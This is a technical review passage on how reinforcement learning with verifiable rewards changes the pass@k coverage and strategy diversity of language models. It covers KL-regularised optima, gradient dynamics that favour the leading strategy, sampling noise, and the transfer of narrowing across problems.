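The comparison of the Qwen model's AIME results before and after mathematics training depends on four questions. On AIME 2024, the trained model never solved two questions that the base model had solved, one three times and the other once in 1,024 samples. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved two questions that the base model never had, one 24 times and the other once. Random guessing would produce about one correct answer. In Cheng and colleagues' statistical test, neither year's change was distinguishable from chance (p = 0.5 for each).

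The clearest gains were on BoxNet, whose puzzles require a plan for moving coloured boxes to their targets. Neither model trained on these puzzles. After mathematics training, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but the number of puzzles it solved rose from 16 to 30 out of 100. It gave 2,819 fewer correct responses on the 16 puzzles it solved both before and after training, and 1,011 correct responses on the 14 it solved only after training. On one of those 14, the base model failed all 1,024 times and the trained model succeeded 749 times, a difference far too large to be luck.

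Base models do better only in some cases, and only with many samples. With up to 64 samples, both trained Qwen models were ahead of the base model on every benchmark except GPQA-Diamond. On AIME 2024, they were still ahead with 256 samples.

### Strategy loss and rare-strategy amplification

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simplified model of reasoning, in which the language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. They assume that any strategy that suits the problem gives the right answer. Training shifts probability towards strategies that worked on the training problems. Coverage depends on which strategies the resulting preferences favour on each test problem. A later section covers how these preferences spread from one problem to another.

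Under strategy loss, training favours strategies that fail on some of the test problems and suppresses all the strategies that would solve them. The trained model then can't solve these problems, even though the base model could with enough samples. Rare-strategy amplification has the opposite effect, because training takes a working strategy that the base model uses so rarely that even many samples usually miss it, and makes it common enough to appear.

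Suppose a test has 100 problems. On 90 of them, training raises the chance that a sample is correct from 20% to 40%. The other ten differ between two scenarios.

| Change on the other ten problems | pass@1, base → trained | pass@1024, base → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy loss: 1% → 0% | 18.1% → 36.0% | 100.0% → 90.0% |
| Amplification: 0.02% → 0.4% | 18.0% → 36.0% | 91.9% → 99.8% |

Pass@1 doubles in both scenarios, but coverage at 1,024 samples depends almost entirely on problems that the model has about a one in a thousand chance of solving per sample.

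The theorem turns these cases into guarantees. For 1,024 samples and a tenth of the problems, its two conditions are as follows:

- If training removes every working strategy on at least 10% of problems, and the base model's success rate is above 0.36% on all but 2.5% of them, the base model's coverage is higher by more than 5 percentage points.
- If the base model's success rate is at most 0.024% on at least 10% of problems, and the trained model's is above 0.36% on all but 2.5%, the trained model's coverage is higher by more than 2.5 points.

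Neither condition requires training to create a strategy. A rise in pass@1024 is therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that the base model already contains the solutions, though it contradicts their finding that coverage shrinks. Even if the base model contains a solution, someone limited to 1,024 samples is unlikely to find it if it appears only once in 50,000.

Real examples resemble both cases, though they don't test the theorem's assumptions. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The Qwen base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first, which makes the calculation fast. After the model was trained on mathematics and code, all 1,024 of its programs were too slow. Strategy loss can therefore affect even problems that a base model solves quite often.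 Across the benchmark, the trained model failed to solve 22 problems that the base model had solved and solved 12 that it hadn't, while pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

### Agents that search for information

An agent, a model that uses tools over several rounds, can fail because it lacks information as well as because it lacks a strategy. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", it must search for the film, read the director's name, and then search for that person. If each attempt allows only one search, repeating the attempt doesn't help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds of interaction.

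The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and trained two versions on the same 200 questions. They used SFT for one, on example search sessions they had built from the dataset's annotations, and GRPO for the other, with a reward for the correct answer. The most informative test used 100 "bridge" questions, which need two searches in sequence, like the example above. The final column counts the different sequences of search queries in 64 attempts at a question.

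| Model | Bridge questions solved (k = 64, T = 5) | Average distinct search sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77 | 40.1 |
| After SFT | 73 | 14.7 |
| After GRPO | 81 | 45.5 |

GRPO gained five questions and lost one, while SFT gained three and lost seven. On a single attempt, the GRPO model was slightly worse than the original (33.5% against 36.3%), and it moved ahead only at about four attempts. In mathematics, the trained model is usually ahead on a single attempt and falls behind as the number of attempts grows.

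Zhai and colleagues read this as a genuine expansion of what the agent can do, but five gains against one loss is weak evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. Failing 64 times is also consistent with a success rate of more than 4%, so the model might have solved some of the "new" questions without training if given more attempts. The evidence for a difference between the two training methods is stronger. GRPO solved nine bridge questions that SFT didn't, and SFT solved one that GRPO didn't. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

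The number of search sequences reflects phrasing as well as strategy, because two queries with different wording can look for the same thing. Still, the fall from 40 to 15 shows that SFT made the agent's searches much more uniform. SFT imitated one fixed style of session here, and more varied examples might have done less damage. Both the original model and the GRPO model gained little from more than two rounds of searching. GRPO had mainly made the agent better at getting a right answer from the same kind of two-step search.

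### When to expect each outcome

Training has more room to raise coverage when the base model solves fewer problems. On MATH500, the Qwen base model already had 97.8% coverage, so training could lower it much more than raise it. On BoxNet, where the two base models had coverage of 34% and 16%, all three trained models improved. Cheng and colleagues note that ProRL's gains followed the same tendency. But Gemma lost coverage on CodeContests despite starting at only 56%.

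A low starting point doesn't help if the model never succeeds during training, because a group of rollouts that are all wrong gives no training signal. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that this leaves the upper limit of what the model can solve unchanged. With 16 rollouts and a success rate of one in a thousand, a group contains a correct response only 1.6% of the time. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that standard on-policy training mostly fails to produce successful rollouts on hard problems. Gains on such problems have to come from elsewhere, as they did when mathematics training improved performance on BoxNet.

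Training data also affects coverage, and the effect is hard to predict. Adding coding problems raised the Qwen model's coverage on BoxNet from 51% to 67% but lowered it from 63.7% to 60.5% on CodeContests, the benchmark closest to the added data.

In mathematics and code, where a base model sampled many times already solves most of the problems it ever will, training is more likely to modestly reduce the number solved than to increase it. *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) also found that RLVR generally loses more correct solutions than it gains. Gains are more likely on tasks where the base model rarely succeeds and training strengthens a strategy that happens to work. With a few dozen samples or fewer, the trained model will usually solve more problems than the base model on both kinds of task.

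## What the training objective asks for

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to raise a quantity called the objective. In the standard case, every correct answer earns the same reward, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the base model. The policy that maximizes this objective uses the correct strategies in the same proportions as the base model, so a trained model that has lost some of them has not reached the optimum. Researchers disagree about why trained models end up narrower than the optimal policy.

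### Forward and reverse KL

For two distributions q and p over responses y, the KL divergence is

KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)]

where log is the natural logarithm. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters because the first distribution supplies the weights in the average. When q is a policy and p is the target it should match, KL(q‖p) is the reverse KL and KL(p‖q) is the forward KL.

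Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so it is large when the policy often produces responses that are rare under the target. Forward KL averages over the target's responses instead, so it is large when the policy rarely produces responses that are common under the target.

Suppose the target has two peaks with 49.5% of the probability each, and a valley between them with 1%.

| Policy | Left peak | Valley | Right peak | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
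|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| One peak | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Evenly spread | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Of the two imperfect policies, the one-peak policy has the lower reverse KL and the evenly spread policy has the lower forward KL, even though a third of its responses fall in the valley. This is why researchers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

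A policy that can match the target exactly has zero divergence under both reverse and forward KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a simulation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. When they fitted a single bell curve to a two-peaked target, the curve covered one peak under reverse KL and spread across both under forward KL. A more flexible distribution, with a separate probability for each outcome, reproduced both peaks under either divergence. The direction of the KL therefore affects the result only if something prevents the policy from matching the target.

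Even then, reverse KL doesn't always make a policy lose a mode. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which a policy already has one mode for old knowledge and another for a new task. Reverse KL can move the new mode towards the target and leave the old one unchanged, while forward KL takes probability from the old mode to cover the target.

### The best possible policy

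Let b(y) be the base model's probability of response y, π(y) the policy's probability, and R(y) the reward. The usual objective for one prompt is the expected reward minus a penalty of strength β:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) R(y) − β KL(π‖b)

Its optimum follows in three steps. First, write out the KL and collect the terms:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / (b(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

This resembles a reverse KL, except that the values b(y) exp(R(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Next, divide them by their total, Z, to get a proper distribution:

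π\*(y) = b(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Finally, substitute π\* into the objective:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so J is highest when the KL is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. Under the best policy, each response's probability is therefore its base probability times exp(reward/β), normalised. Maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to π\*.

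The result predates language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Todorov found an optimum of this form in control theory in 2007, and Kappen independently obtained related results in 2005. *BASIS* (2026) derives it differently, using a Lagrange multiplier, and notes that the objective is concave in the response probabilities. An optimiser that could adjust those probabilities directly would therefore not get stuck at a worse local maximum, but real training adjusts a network's weights, so that guarantee no longer holds.

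### Equally rewarded answers keep their odds

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z:

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [b(y₁)/b(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

If both responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, the exponential factor is 1, so their relative odds are the same as in the base model for any β above zero. This also holds for whole strategies if one compares only their correct responses.

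Suppose a base model solves a problem with mode A in 20% of its responses and with mode B in 0.2%, and the rest are wrong. The optimum depends on β as follows.

| | Mode A | Mode B | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 0.2% | 79.8% |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 40.4% | 0.40% | 59.2% |
| Optimum, β = 0.25 | 92.3% | 0.92% | 6.7% |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.02% |

As β approaches zero, A approaches 99% and B approaches 1%. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the filtered model, because it is the base model with the incorrect responses removed. Among distributions that produce only correct responses, it is the closest to the base model in reverse KL.

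B is five times as common in the filtered model as before, so the chance of seeing it at least once in 64 samples rises from 12% to 47%. The model still looks concentrated, since 99 out of 100 answers use A. PCMD, the chance that two correct responses use different modes, is 0.02 both before and after.

The optimum therefore can't explain the losses that experiments have found. It raises the chance of a correct answer on every training problem that the base model sometimes solves, so it can't lower pass@k on those problems. It also leaves each problem's PCMD unchanged. D'Aliberti and colleagues measured large average drops in PCMD after training, so training must have changed the relative probabilities of correct modes.

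Adding an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness, makes the optimum's odds between equally rewarded responses more even. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a bonus of strength η, these odds become the base odds raised to the power β/(β + η). If η equals β, odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1. The bonus also weakens the effect of the reward, so more of the probability stays on incorrect responses.

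### Unequal rewards

Small differences in reward can greatly change the odds. At β = 0.02, a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by exp(5), or about 148. If A's reward were 0.1 higher than B's, the odds in favor of A would rise from 100 to 1 to about 14,800 to 1, and B would almost never be sampled. If B's reward were 0.1 higher, B would account for about 60% of correct responses. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the same gap multiplies the odds by more than 10^43.

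The two modes are equally likely when B's extra reward equals β times the logarithm of A's initial odds over B. At β = 0.02 and odds of 100 to 1, that is 0.02 × log 100 = 0.092. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with 100 possible outcomes, where the rarer of two good outcomes earned a reward of 1 and the more common one earned 0.75. Under the rule, the preference should switch at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. They also use the rule to design a remedy that gives rarer correct answers a larger reward.

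Replacing the penalty with a forward one, β KL(b‖π), gives a different optimum:

π(y) = β b(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded answers have the same denominator, so they again keep their base odds. Some algorithms may apply this penalty by accident. GX-Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that GRPO's estimate of the reverse KL may actually have been an estimate of the forward KL.

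Under both penalties, unequal rewards shift probability toward the mode with the higher reward, but at very different rates. The next table assumes that the base model splits its responses evenly between two modes, with rewards of 1 and 0.9.

| β | Share of the lower-reward mode, reverse penalty | Share of the lower-reward mode, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 9.0% |
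| 0.001 | less than 10^−43 | 0.5% |

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under a forward penalty, the best strategy dominates once the reward gap is large enough relative to β. The combined share of all other strategies is at most β(1 − s)/Δ, where s is the best strategy's share in the base model and Δ is its smallest lead in reward. In the example, this bound is 0.5% at β = 0.001. A mode with that share would appear at least once in 512 samples about 92% of the time. Both optima are concentrated, but under a reverse penalty the weaker mode would be too rare to find with any feasible number of samples.

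The optimal policy is less accurate under the forward penalty than under the reverse penalty. In the example with A and B at β = 0.1, it gives a wrong answer 7.8% of the time under the forward penalty and 0.02% under the reverse.

### When the penalty is small or absent

Some training runs set β to zero, which removes the penalty. With a verifier that gives only 0 or 1, the objective is then the probability of a correct answer. Dymetman shows that every distribution over correct answers maximizes this objective, whether it always repeats one answer or preserves all of the base model's variety. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise finds that RLVR objectives do not depend on how a policy divides its probability among correct responses.

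Any positive β, however small, breaks the tie that exists at β = 0 in favour of the filtered model, but the advantage can be tiny. For a policy that is always correct, the objective is lower than for the filtered model by exactly β times the policy's KL from the filtered model. In the example with A and B, dropping B completely lowers the objective by about 0.01β. Even dropping one of two equally common modes would lower it by only 0.69β. At β = 0.001, a gain in accuracy of 0.07 percentage points would make up for that.

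Dymetman gives an example with three correct answers, to which the base model assigns 10%, 22% and 18%, and two incorrect ones at 25% each. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their base proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of its responses. Given these probabilities, the concentrated policy has the higher objective whenever β is below about 0.064, though neither policy is the optimum.

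The same β controls two different effects. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the reverse KL penalty into parts:

KL(π‖b) = (cost of changing the accuracy) + z × (KL among correct answers) + (1 − z) × (KL among incorrect answers)

where z is the policy's accuracy. A lower β makes it cheaper to become more accurate, but it also weakens the protection for the mix of correct strategies. The forward KL splits in the same way, except that the weight on the correct answers is the base model's accuracy, which is low on hard problems.

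A single value of β also has different effects on different problems. By Dymetman's formula, an optimum with 90% accuracy requires a β of 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Instead of fixing β, the first project to apply RLHF to language models raised or lowered it during training to keep the KL near a chosen value, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*.

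### Three explanations for the narrowing

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) regard the filtered model as a good target because it keeps every correct solution. They attribute the loss of diversity to the standard objective's use of reverse KL, which lets the trained model miss some of the target's peaks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the same explanation and trains with an approximation to forward KL.

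If a policy could match the target exactly, both divergences would have the same optimum, so this explanation holds only if the model can't represent the target or training stops before reaching it. Kruszewski and colleagues partly accept this in their conclusion, which attributes the loss to the choice of divergence "within a restricted parametric family", meaning a set of policies that may not include the target. They add that the divergence could also matter by changing the path of training, and that they have not separated the two effects.

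The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check each proof. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |

The run that lost coverage had no KL penalty. At β = 0, the objective is no longer equivalent to a reverse KL, because there is no single target distribution. The run with a strong reverse KL penalty kept its coverage but gained less accuracy. These two runs show that removing the penalty can reduce coverage, but not that reverse KL causes the loss. The stronger evidence that it does comes from separate runs in which the researchers varied the divergence itself, covered in a later section on filtering.

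The run with β = 0.1 also ended far from its theoretical optimum. For a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, the formula predicts 99.6% accuracy after training. The actual average was 60.7%. Part of the gap must come from testing on new problems, since the formula applies only to the training problems, but a gap this large suggests that training was also incomplete.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target is already concentrated under common settings, whichever KL the penalty uses, so even perfect optimisation would give a policy with little variety. Their mathematics supports this when rewards are unequal and β is small. When rewards are equal, the target is concentrated only if the base model already strongly favours one correct mode. The researchers count a target as diverse only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. By that standard the 99-to-1 split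 between A and B isn't diverse, but the base model's correct answers already had the same split. Their theory explains why training doesn't make a rare strategy as common as the leading one, but not why equally rewarded strategies become less balanced than they were.

In one of their own experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run ended with the model giving only one answer. This was usually 1, which the base model preferred, but apparently 2 in the other collapsed runs. The training target's optimum would have kept both answers in their base proportions, so it can't explain either the collapse or the runs that favoured 2. The cause must lie in how training searched for that optimum.

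d'Aliberti and colleagues blame that search. They point out that a binary reward doesn't favour a concentrated policy over a varied one, and they attribute the concentration to the updates, which reinforce whichever modes the model currently samples most. Their mathematical analysis leaves out the KL penalty, so it applies most directly to runs with β at or near zero. There it agrees with Dymetman's result, because an objective that is flat across all correct policies leaves the choice among them to the updates.

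Part of the disagreement comes from using "forward KL" for two different things. Kruszewski and colleagues mean the divergence between the filtered model and the policy, while GX-Chen and colleagues mean a penalty for moving away from the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, training with a forward penalty is not equivalent to minimising the forward KL to any fixed target, so evidence about one doesn't settle the other. For instance, Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, used penalties from a broader family of divergences, which keep referring back to the initial policy, and improved both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. This supports changing the penalty but doesn't test whether the filtered model is a better target.

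### What a limited model can represent

To match the filtered model, a language model must weight each token's base probability by the chance that the base model would finish correctly after writing that token. Early in a hard problem, it must therefore predict which approaches will succeed before trying them. Repeating one correct solution is much easier, because the model only has to make a single token likely at each position. Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple verifiers, no standard language model can match the filtered model exactly.

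A limitation of this kind can turn equal rewards into unequal ones. Suppose a base model chooses equally often between two strategies, which succeed in 90% and 80% of attempts. A model that could avoid every failed attempt would reach the filtered model, in which the weaker strategy still produces 47% of responses. But if the model can only choose between the strategies, without making either more reliable, their success rates act as their rewards. The gap is 0.1, so at β = 0.02 the better strategy becomes 148 times as common as the weaker one, which falls below 1% of responses. The best policy available to the model is then highly concentrated, even though the verifier gives every correct answer the same reward. In this case, the explanation based on limited models and the one based on a concentrated target describe the same effect.

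Dymetman demonstrates the effect of limited capacity in a model small enough for exact calculation. The model generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the base model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can be reliably correct only if the first token can always be inferred from the middle one. The policy can meet this condition by repeating the first token in the other two positions or by always generating the same correct sequence.

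At β = 0.2, the optimised policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. That left at most about 3% for the other six correct sequences, which have about 49% of the probability in the filtered model. At β = 0.1, the policy put 97% on 000 alone.

Dymetman also calculated which policy of this type has the lowest forward KL from the filtered model. It kept much more variety, but it was correct only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. For a policy this limited, minimizing forward KL avoids the collapse but loses nearly all the gain in accuracy. A real language model can look back at every earlier token, so it doesn't have this limitation, and the trade-off may be much milder.

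The policy still collapsed when Dymetman let the last token depend on both earlier ones, even though it could then represent the filtered model exactly. Trained from the base model with a small β, it gave almost the same answer every time. The calculation used exact gradients, so sampling noise did not cause the collapse. Early in training, the steep gain in accuracy pushed the policy towards a single answer before it could get near the filtered model. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, even though the objective and its optimum were the same.

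## How training updates favour the strategy already in the lead

In Dymetman's calculation, a policy collapsed even though the optimum of its objective kept every correct answer. A smaller case with two correct strategies and one wrong outcome can be worked out by hand, and it shows how ordinary updates can cause such a collapse.

### The gradient for two correct strategies

Suppose a model gives each possible outcome i of a problem a score z_i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

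p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

If r_i is the reward for outcome i, the expected reward is J = Σ_k p_k r_k. Raising z_i slightly increases p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and reduces every other p_k at the rate p_i p_k. The effect on J is therefore

∂J/∂z_i = p_i(1 − p_i) r_i − Σ_{k≠i} p_i p_k r_k = p_i (r_i − J)

The bracketed term is the outcome's advantage, its reward minus the average reward. The factor p_i appears because on-policy training reinforces an outcome only when the model produces it.

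Suppose a model uses strategy A with probability 0.3 and strategy B with probability 0.1, both earning a reward of 1, and gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, earning 0. The average reward is 0.4, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.6 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −0.4. In a step of size 1, A's score rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, B's rises by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the wrong answer's falls by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The new probabilities are 0.383 for A, 0.113 for B and 0.504 for the wrong answer. Both strategies have become more likely, but A is now 3.4 times as likely as B, up from 3 times.

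With very small training steps, the logarithm of the odds of A over B grows at the rate (p_A − p_B)(1 − P), where P is the model's accuracy. This rate is positive as long as A leads and some responses are wrong, so the odds keep shifting towards A until accuracy reaches 1.

| Accuracy | A | B | Odds of A over B | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30.0% | 10.0% | 3.0 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 38.7% | 11.3% | 3.4 | 0.35 |
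| 75% | 62.7% | 12.3% | 5.1 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 8.0 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 95.0% | 4.0% | 24 | 0.08 |
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74 | 0.03 |

At 90% accuracy, B is as common as it was before training, although its share of correct responses has fallen from 25% to 11%. Someone drawing many samples would not yet notice a loss. B becomes rarer than it was at the start only as the model removes its last errors. This may partly explain why, in the run by Yue and colleagues, most of the gain in accuracy came early and most of the loss in coverage came later.

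### What the idealised results assume

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same rule for any two outcomes. Their log-odds change at the rate p_i a_i − p_j a_j, where a is the advantage. In the abstract, they instead describe the log-odds as changing in proportion to the difference in reward, which would leave the odds between two equally rewarded strategies unchanged.

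The natural policy gradient, an alternative to the ordinary gradient, changes each score by the advantage alone, without the factor p_i. In the example, the scores of A and B would both rise by 0.6, so the odds of A over B would stay at 3. The ordinary gradient increases A's lead because it multiplies each strategy's change by p_i, the probability that the model uses it. Sinha and colleagues propose a remedy, covered later, that cancels this factor.

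d'Aliberti and colleagues apply the analysis to solution modes. They give each mode its own independent score and assume infinitely small steps in the average direction of the update, with no KL penalty, entropy bonus or clipping. Under these assumptions, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL move the scores in the same direction and differ only in speed. If one correct mode starts out more likely than every other, accuracy approaches 1 and so does that mode's share of the correct responses. Researchers call this outcome "winner-takes-all".

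Each assumption limits how far the result applies to real training. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable even with a KL penalty, but a penalty changes the objective and pulls back any strategy whose share has grown beyond what it was in the base model. The outcome depends on how strong that pull is. In the example at 99% accuracy, the push that separates A from B is about 44 times as strong as the pull when β = 0.001, but less than half as strong when β = 0.1.

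The leading strategy can also lose its lead if it is less reliable. Suppose A still has a probability of 0.3 but works only half the time, while B has a probability of 0.1 and always works. The average reward is 0.25, and both scores rise by the same amount at first, since 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1 × 0.75. As the average reward rises, A's advantage shrinks proportionally faster than B's, and B overtakes A. Something like this may have happened on the pattern-matching problem from Cheng and colleagues, where binary search became the main route only after training.

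A strategy can be worded in many ways, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those wordings, so giving it a single score is a simplification. Sinha and colleagues illustrate one consequence with a grid puzzle in which 35 paths lead to one outcome and 7 lead to another with the same reward. Early in GRPO training, samples reached both outcomes, but eventually nearly all of them reached the one with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus. A strategy that a model can write in many ways may have a similar early advantage.

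Whether that head start grows depends on how much reinforcing one wording strengthens the others. If every wording had its own score and the same probability, all the scores would rise by the same amount, and a strategy with 20 wordings would keep its 4-to-1 lead over one with five. A language model shares its weights across wordings, so an update to one probably strengthens similar ones, but the theorems only assume this link.

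### Learning from a few rollouts

In practice, each update uses a small sample of rollouts instead of the exact average. If two correct strategies each have a probability of 20%, they appear equally often in only 16% of groups of 16 rollouts. In the other groups, one appears more often by chance and gets more reinforcement. Its lead may disappear in the next step, but until then the model is more likely to sample it again.

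*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* tests this with a small simulated policy that has three correct outcomes. Even when the outcomes started equally likely, GRPO amplified whichever one it sampled most by chance. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded the answers 1 and 2 equally, and some runs settled on the one the base model was less likely to give. Sampling noise could also explain that result.

Sampling noise affects rare strategies most. A strategy with a probability of 1% appears at least once in a group of 16 rollouts only 15% of the time (1 − 0.99^16). In the other 85% of groups, its score gets no reinforcement, while the scores of correct strategies that do appear go up. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the average size of the update to a strategy's score is at most 2Mp(1 − p), where p is the strategy's probability and M is the largest possible advantage. Making a rare strategy ten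 times rarer cuts this limit by about a factor of ten, so the strategy also recovers more slowly.

Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, measured how often recovery happens in a simulation with 300 possible responses, each with its own score. Two groups of responses represented two correct strategies, and all other responses were wrong. In the first test, each strategy had 20 responses, and the two strategies started equally likely. Exact updates would have kept them equal, but with 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per step they drifted apart, and the drift was generally worse with fewer rollouts.

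The second test also varied the size of the second strategy, from 20 responses down to five, and included a KL penalty of 0.01 or 0.05. Li and colleagues called a strategy under-sampled once a group of rollouts contained, on average, fewer than one example of it. The second strategy became under-sampled within 1,000 steps in 832 of 900 runs. It rose back above the threshold during the next 200 steps in only 2.6% of those runs, and in the typical run its probability fell almost to zero.

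The threshold is easy to cross because, with eight rollouts, it is a probability of 12.5%, and the smallest strategy began at about 19%. The low rate of recovery is therefore more informative than the high rate of crossing, especially since the runs included a KL penalty whose optimum keeps both strategies in their original proportions. However, the simulation has no shared weights, and in a real model, training on other problems might bring a lost strategy back.

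### When every rollout gets the same reward

Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward give no training signal, and they become common at high accuracy. If a model solves a problem 50% of the time, almost every group of 16 rollouts contains both right and wrong answers. At 90% accuracy, all 16 are correct in 19% of groups, and at 99% accuracy, all 16 are correct in 85% of groups.

Both learning and the drift toward the leading strategy slow on problems that the model solves. Once every rollout on a problem is correct, the verifier's scores provide no signal for changing the model, so further training on that problem does not reduce whatever variety of strategies remains there.

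Narrowing leaves the model with less training signal from unsolved problems, which makes the narrowing harder to reverse. The concentrated model in the background section used strategy B 1% of the time. On problems that only B solves, 85% of its groups would contain 16 failed attempts with A, so the model would rarely get the chance to learn that B works there.

d'Aliberti and colleagues counted how often this happened in their own training. In one set of Dr. GRPO runs on the Python task, only 1.5% of updates contained any signal from new rollouts. The models weren't short of things to learn, since by the end they solved only 34% of the test problems within eight attempts. When all the rollouts for a problem are nearly identical, they get the same reward whether they are right or wrong.

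Generating 50% more rollouts didn't help. With 12 passes through the data instead of eight, pass@8 averaged over the five tasks went from 44.4% to 43.4%, and on Python it dropped from 33.8% to 18.2%. With eight passes but a group size of 24 instead of 16, the share of updates with both correct and incorrect rollouts rose only from 16.1% to 18.5%, and average pass@8 was 43.5%. PCMD stayed at or below 0.013 in every case. Larger groups reduce sampling noise, but they can't restore variety that the model has already lost.

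### How narrowing spreads to other problems

The model's behaviour on an unsolved problem still changes during training, because updates for other problems alter the same weights. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) looked for this effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on competition mathematics. It treated the rollouts from training as one series of samples and compared them with the same number of samples from the unchanged base model.

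The models under training solved problems faster than the base models at first but ended up having solved fewer. This could not happen if training on one problem did not affect the others, because the model would still behave like the base model on any problem it had not yet solved. The trained models also produced fewer different final answers on the problems they had not solved. Song and colleagues call this a transfer of the loss of diversity from solved problems to unsolved ones.

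A model can give fewer different answers without using fewer strategies. All the answers to an unsolved problem are wrong, so a model that makes fewer careless slips would also give fewer different answers. The two models also left different problems unsolved. The number of problems solved doesn't have these weaknesses, and it shows that changes learned on some problems made others harder to solve.

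Cheng and colleagues describe mathematically how such a change could spread. Their model represents each problem x by a list of numbers φ(x), its features. The overlap c between a new problem and a training problem measures how far their features point in the same direction, and is zero if they have nothing in common. For each strategy, the theorem takes the factor by which training changed its probability on each training problem, raises that factor to the power c, and multiplies the strategy's original probability on the new problem by the results:

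π_t(z|x′) ∝ π_0(z|x′) × Π_i [π_t(z|x_i) / π_0(z|x_i)]^c(x′, x_i)

Here z is a strategy, x′ is the new problem, the x_i are the training problems, and π_0 and π_t are the policies before and after t steps.

Suppose training on one problem raises A from 50% to 90% and lowers B from 50% to 10%, which multiplies the odds of A over B by 9. On a new problem, the base model chose A 30% of the time and B 70%. If the overlap between the two problems is 0.5, training multiplies the odds on the new problem by 3 (the square root of 9), which raises A to 56%. Overlaps with several training problems add up, so four such problems multiply the odds by 81 and raise A to 97%. If only B works on the new problem, the model's success rate falls from 70% to 3%, even though no update used that problem.

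The theorem also shows that strategies can disappear from new problems without any winner-takes-all dynamics. Cheng and colleagues consider training to completion with a KL penalty just above zero. On the training problems, the correct strategies keep their original odds. On a new problem, only the strategies with the most support survive, where support is the total overlap with training problems on which the strategy works. If A works on three equally similar training problems and B on two of them, B does not survive on the new problem. Cheng and colleagues note that without the penalty, the policy keeps only the correct strategies that were most likely at the start.

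These results assume that features stay fixed during training and that different training problems have independent features. A real model's features change, and many training problems closely resemble each other. The theorem fits the finding that training on mathematics alone reduced the number of routes on programming problems, but Cheng and colleagues did not use measured overlaps to predict which routes would disappear.

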